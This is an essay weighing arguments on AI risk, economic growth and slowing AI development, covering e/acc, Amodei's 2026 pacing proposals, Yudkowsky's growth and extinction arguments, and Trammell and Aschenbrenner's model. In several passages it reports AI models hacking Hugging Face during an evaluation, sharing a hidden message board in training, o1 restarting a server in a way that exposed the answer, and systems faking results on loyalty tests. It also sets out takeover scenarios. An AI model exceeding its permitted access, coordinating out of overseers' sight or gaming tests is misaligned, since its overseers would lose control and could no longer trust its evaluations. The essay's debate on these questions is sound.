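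Andreessen makes a stronger point when he asks what evidence would prove the worriers wrong, and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. Events in 2026 provide part of an answer. OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. It emerged only afterwards that models in training had shared what amounted to a message board for months. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz says that many people have become far more alarmed, and that they should be, given what they believed before. The hack does not show that AI would try to kill anyone, but it weakens Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster.

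Andreessen compares people who worry about AI to a doomsday cult. Members of a close-knit group can repeat the same mistake, so the comparison gives outsiders a reason not to be impressed by widespread agreement on LessWrong, but it doesn't show whether the group is wrong.

### Does e/acc care whether humans survive?

In December 2023, *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, and Mowshowitz condemned the magazine for doing so. According to Mowshowitz, Jezos favours actions that would probably kill everyone, and thinks this would be good. He adds that most of the movement disagrees. Citing surveys, he estimates that perhaps 15% of people who put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles accept human extinction. The estimate is rough and covers a self-selected group.

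Several LessWrong commenters thought he had misread the founder. One passed on a friend's view that Jezos expects markets to keep AI friendly, because killing everyone would destroy value. On this reading, Jezos does not expect AI to kill humans, but would be glad for machines to carry on if humans died out for some other reason. Others quoted his statement that evolution would favour conscious machines, which suggests that he cares about consciousness. Another commenter replied that Jezos uses so much irony and jargon that his writing supports several readings.

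The commenters have a point. The movement's founding document denies any special loyalty to biological life, but that is not the same as predicting that people will die. The economist Robin Hanson more clearly holds the view that Mowshowitz attributes to Jezos. He expects machines with very different values to replace biological humans, regards those machines as our descendants and thinks the alternative is worse.

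Evidence can't settle a disagreement about whether it would be good for machines to succeed humanity. Yudkowsky made this point about debating Jezos, who he thinks agrees with him about what would happen but likes it. Evidence does matter to anyone who would accept machine successors only if they were conscious. Nobody knows whether the first superintelligence would be conscious, and the e/acc founders offer little support for their claim that evolution would ensure it. As one commenter noted, people who want to preserve consciousness therefore have their own reason not to rush.

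### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In autumn 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, took up part of the critics' case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed the call, and that the White House pushed back. Smith says the administration worried that slower AI progress might slow economic growth.

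*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes a law with five elements, including outside evaluators inside AI companies and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks developers' choices set the odds of disaster, and that good choices can make the risk very small. He rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds, which is roughly how Alexander's casino example works.

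In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He accepts that careless developers can make the danger much worse, but argues that Anthropic is itself racing towards superintelligence and encouraging others to race. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". He supports Amodei's view that federal law should leave states free to regulate the most advanced AI more strictly, but would let it override the states on deepfakes, content labels and child safety.

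Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. A LessWrong reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

The delay counts against Andreessen's suggestion that AI executives who warn of danger want regulation that will shut out smaller competitors, because an executive with that motive would have little reason to hold back his own product. But the delay may have had some benefit for Anthropic, since Amodei says that responsible practices help it recruit.

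Other critics want much more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead.

On Cowen's forecast, losing six weeks of AI-driven growth would reduce income by about 0.06%. Andreessen would count deaths instead. If AI could prevent one death in a hundred, delaying its cures by six weeks would lead to about 70,000 more deaths. If other companies kept working during a six-week wait and the cures arrived only a few days late, far fewer people would die waiting, but the world might also gain only a few days to prepare.

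## Is growth worth anything if superintelligence is misaligned?

Yudkowsky disagrees with the growth-first view more deeply than Alexander or Mowshowitz. He suspects that economic growth, not only AI research, shortens the time people have to make AI safe. He also thinks a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, ending whatever growth had achieved. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

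### Would a poorer world have more time?

Yudkowsky grew up believing that growth was perhaps the main thing separating modern life from the Middle Ages. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), he still called "growth is good" an excellent first approximation. But he saw the future as a race between Friendly AI (FAI, his older term for aligned AI) and unfriendly AI, and he thought growth would help unfriendly AI.

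Yudkowsky expected safety work to be mathematical and to depend on a chain of insights, each building on the one before, so hiring more people wouldn't speed it up much. But he thought people might build unfriendly AI by cobbling together many separate pieces, and extra staff and computing power would speed that up a great deal. A richer world has more of both. He therefore preferred a world in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one in which it was due in 2035.

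He asked whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to speed up growth. He had thought of writing about ideas such as a national network of self-driving electric cars, but hesitated because they might work and increase growth. He did not propose slowing the economy on purpose, which he thought would achieve little and could be risky.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong contributor, made an argument that does not depend on how well people can divide up the work. In his example, unsafe AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and the world puts 10 units a year into unsafe AI but only 1 into safe AI. With no growth, unsafe AI arrives after 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year along with the economy, unsafe AI arrives after about 35 years (more exactly, 37).

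Either way, people will have done only 100 units of safety work by the deadline, a twentieth of what they need. But the stagnant world has six more decades in which something else could change. Suppose concern about AI spreads and adds 5% a year to the growth of safety work, whatever the economy does. People in the stagnant world then complete about 2,600 units in time, which is enough, while people in the growing world complete about 340. Yudkowsky thought something like this was happening, because the movement worried about AI was growing faster than the economy. But economic growth could help such a movement too, and nobody in the discussion knew by how much.

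Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later worked at OpenAI, thought Yudkowsky was worrying about a tiny effect. In his comments on the post, he listed the argument's conditions, including that AI will decide how the future goes, that it will come fairly soon and that the main obstacle is developing a theory, which people can only do step by step. He gave each condition at most an even chance, and all of them together less than 1%. He estimated that a 1% rise in economic productivity would make the future about 0.00002% worse. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough conditions, and he put the odds of the main ones at between two to one and ten to one in favour.

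Christiano made the better objection that growth speeds up most things people are trying to do, including science, education and improving government. It doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters, and he expected that it sped up wars less than it sped up technology. A faster-growing world should therefore go through fewer wars before it develops advanced AI. Yudkowsky asked whether the world would have been safer if it had reached its 2013 level of development in 2003. He found that comparison harder to judge, and said the debate had made him question his conclusion but not reject it.

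It also matters why growth is slow. Another commenter, Kawoomba, pointed out that a cold war between America and China would slow the economy while speeding up military research. Yudkowsky agreed that research is such a small part of the economy that other effects could easily outweigh that of growth.

Katja Grace, another AI researcher, thought he had the effect on sequential work backwards. If the population stays the same and each person gets more done, one researcher can do in a career what used to take several. Growth would then let a single person work through a longer series of insights. She acknowledged that this argument fails if growth speeds up everything except thinking. A self-driving car may give a mathematician an extra hour a day, but it won't help them finish a difficult proof ten times sooner.

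### Can a richer world afford to be safer?

One commenter on the 2013 post suggested that prosperous societies would spend proportionally more on AI safety, because such work is a luxury in the short term. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher turned investor, work out a similar idea mathematically. They start with a world that already has dangerous technology, so every year carries some chance of catastrophe. If *X* is the yearly risk added up over the whole future, the chance of surviving for good is *e*^−*X*.

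Suppose people must live through a century of 0.1% yearly risk before better technology makes them safe. Then *X* is 0.1 and the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. If they develop twice as fast and reach safety in 50 years, the chance falls to 4.9%. If they stop developing halfway, the yearly risk never ends, and a catastrophe eventually happens.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a government that can give up consumption to buy safety. As in Jones's models, richer people will give up more consumption to stay alive. Yearly risk therefore climbs at first and falls later, as pollution often does in developing economies. In one example, jumping ahead by ten years of growth raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65% to 65.7%. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a later version of the paper, concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be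 high. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, called it "self-recommending" in a 2025 post of the same title.

This is a good reason not to slow the whole economy, but a much weaker reason to race towards superintelligence. The model applies best when the danger comes from living with a technology year after year. If the danger comes from switching on a new system for the first time, going faster may make no difference or make things worse, and never switching it on is safest. The dangerous period in the model's examples also lasts for decades, long enough for people to grow richer and demand more safety, while a race between AI companies might be over in a few years.

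Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge these limits. They assume that governments choose safety policies well, and they show that if technology speeds up while protection improves at an independent pace, the chance of survival can fall to zero. This is close to what Wei Dai feared. They also say their results do not support opponents of heavy AI regulation, and they name Andreessen as a possible example.

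Slowing only AI would leave most of the economy free to grow, but the delay helps only if safety researchers use the time well. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explores this using assumptions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its scenario, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. Fear of rivals limits any delay to a year, for a total of 30 months.

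To keep the risk near 1% a month, researchers must halve the danger almost six times. That takes about 17 months if the company devotes all its computing power to safety. If the researchers were half as productive, it would take 34 months and the company would miss the deadline. Gan also tests a plan in which the company does safety research before resuming development. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, an 8% risk of catastrophe remains and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service.

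### Why Yudkowsky expects everyone to die

Yudkowsky made his second claim at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like present methods, it will kill everyone, but they do not predict when this will happen.

They first claim that machines can become better than people at predicting and steering events, since nothing in physics prevents it. AI that helps build better AI could reach that point quickly. Nobody could read such a system's goals from its billions of internal numbers. Training favours systems that succeed, and persistence helps them succeed, so training tends to produce systems that behave as if they want things. Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2025) retells an example from a hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model. The server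 o1 was supposed to break into was not running, so o1 found a way to start it that also revealed the answer.

An AI system may end up with goals its developers did not intend. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and it produced people who love ice cream and use birth control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to go wrong in a similar way, producing drives that lead to good behaviour in training and very different behaviour elsewhere. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people, because it could build better workers, and it could put our resources to other purposes. It would also have a reason to remove us, since we might build a rival. We would get only one attempt at making it safe.

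Developers can test an AI for loyalty to their aims and retrain it if it fails. Evolution never did this with people, so the comparison with evolution leaves out an important difference. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a capable system may recognise a test and fake the result, which makes testing unreliable but not necessarily useless.

Critics have also disputed the claim that there will be only one attempt. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a reviewer who works on AI risk argues that the path to superintelligence will offer many chances to reduce the danger. A superintelligence might also face competitors. The book's fictional example assumes that one AI gains a large lead over all the others, which Mowshowitz considers one of the example's more debatable steps.

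In 2021 Yudkowsky remarked that growth could stay near 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. GDP would then give no warning, and Cowen's forecast of modest growth could be correct right up to the end. If AI improved more gradually, companies would probably use it to produce far more before it could overpower anybody, and the increase would show in the growth figures. Christiano thought a very sudden takeover by a single system unlikely.

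### Could people survive by trading?

Some optimists hope that people could earn a living alongside a superintelligence. They appeal to comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Suppose an AI can make 1,000 chips or 100 tables a day, and a person can make one chip or one table. The AI gives up ten chips for each table it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the person makes tables and sells them to the AI for five chips each, both gain.

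But this only shows that trading is better than ignoring each other. The person also uses land, energy and sunlight. If the AI could use those to produce more than the person's tables are worth, it would gain more by taking those resources. According to *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, Yudkowsky argues that Ricardo's law did not guarantee that horses would stay out of the glue factory once cars arrived, or that Europeans would leave Native Americans their land.

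Yudkowsky rejects another hope, that a superintelligence would spare Earth because it would lose almost nothing by doing so. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he calculates that Earth intercepts about 0.000000045% of the Sun's light. An AI collecting the rest would give up that share by leaving us in the light. The same share of luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77.18, and Arnault does not give that amount to everyone who wants it, even though it is a tiny part of his wealth.

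Yudkowsky is right that an AI wouldn't necessarily save us just because doing so would take few of its resources. But because it would take so few, very slight concern for people would be enough, as long as the AI didn't see them as a threat. So this part of the argument depends on whether training would leave a superintelligence with that concern.

### How much depends on near-certain doom?

Even if misaligned superintelligence eventually kills everyone, growth is worth something to the people who live before then. An extra percentage point of annual growth would make them about 22% richer after 20 years. But they would lose the later compounding that Cowen's argument depends on.

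Whether catastrophe is nearly certain matters more for deciding what to do about AI. Alexander's review of the book, released by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast as *Book Review* (2025), puts MIRI's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity at around 95–99%. He and most other people in AI safety think there is "some chance, 5 or 15 or 30 percent" that AI will turn against humanity catastrophically. He also worries that humanity might gradually lose its importance, as kings and nobles did, and that delaying AI too aggressively could also be dangerous.

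Suppose, for illustration, that a worldwide ban carries a 10% chance of some other permanent disaster before people learn to build AI safely, while ordinary safety measures would halve the risk from AI. If AI has a 97% chance of killing everyone, humanity has a 90% chance of survival with the ban and about 52% with ordinary measures. If the risk is 15%, ordinary measures raise the chance of survival to about 93%, so the ban is more dangerous. If the risk is 30%, ordinary measures give only 85%, so the ban is safer. The better policy can therefore change within Alexander's own range.

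Consistent with that uncertainty, Alexander wants to keep AI companies honest and transparent, help responsible ones such as Anthropic stay competitive, and fund research into how AI systems form goals. He expects that as the threat gets closer, people will understand it better and public support for dealing with it will grow. MIRI compares these policies to wearing a hard hat against an asteroid, and doubts there will be a clear enough warning.

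In a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large AI training runs. The book's version would put all computing power that could train or run more powerful AI under international monitoring. Anyone with more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 would have to accept inspection. Governments would also ban publishing research on more powerful AI techniques. If a country refused to join and began building a dangerous data centre, the others would destroy the data centre, by airstrike if necessary, even if that country threatened nuclear retaliation.

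Many other people who worry about AI reject this plan. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reports that mainstream safety organisations think governments could not carry out such policies, and that doing so would wreck the world economy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect most people's daily lives to change very little.

Mowshowitz's position is between Alexander's and Yudkowsky's. He would change the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to say "everyone *probably* dies", and he thinks nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions. But he is not convinced that a global ban is the only way to survive. For now he wants governments to develop the ability to negotiate and enforce a treaty in case they need one, and he thinks a pause by only one country would not help.

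Events in 2026 have given both sides some support. In both the Hugging Face hack and the shared message board incident, OpenAI's models did things their developers had not intended, much as Yudkowsky would expect. But neither incident shows an AI trying to seize power for some larger goal of its own, and people survived and could learn from both. They look like the kind of warnings Alexander is counting on. To work on safety, Anthropic has also delayed training its next model, but only by weeks, and Yudkowsky thinks a solution would take decades.

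Amodei is more hopeful, because he thinks safety researchers get much more done with current AI models. If so, safety progress may depend less on a slow chain of human insights than Yudkowsky assumed in 2013. But as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much that research reduces the danger.
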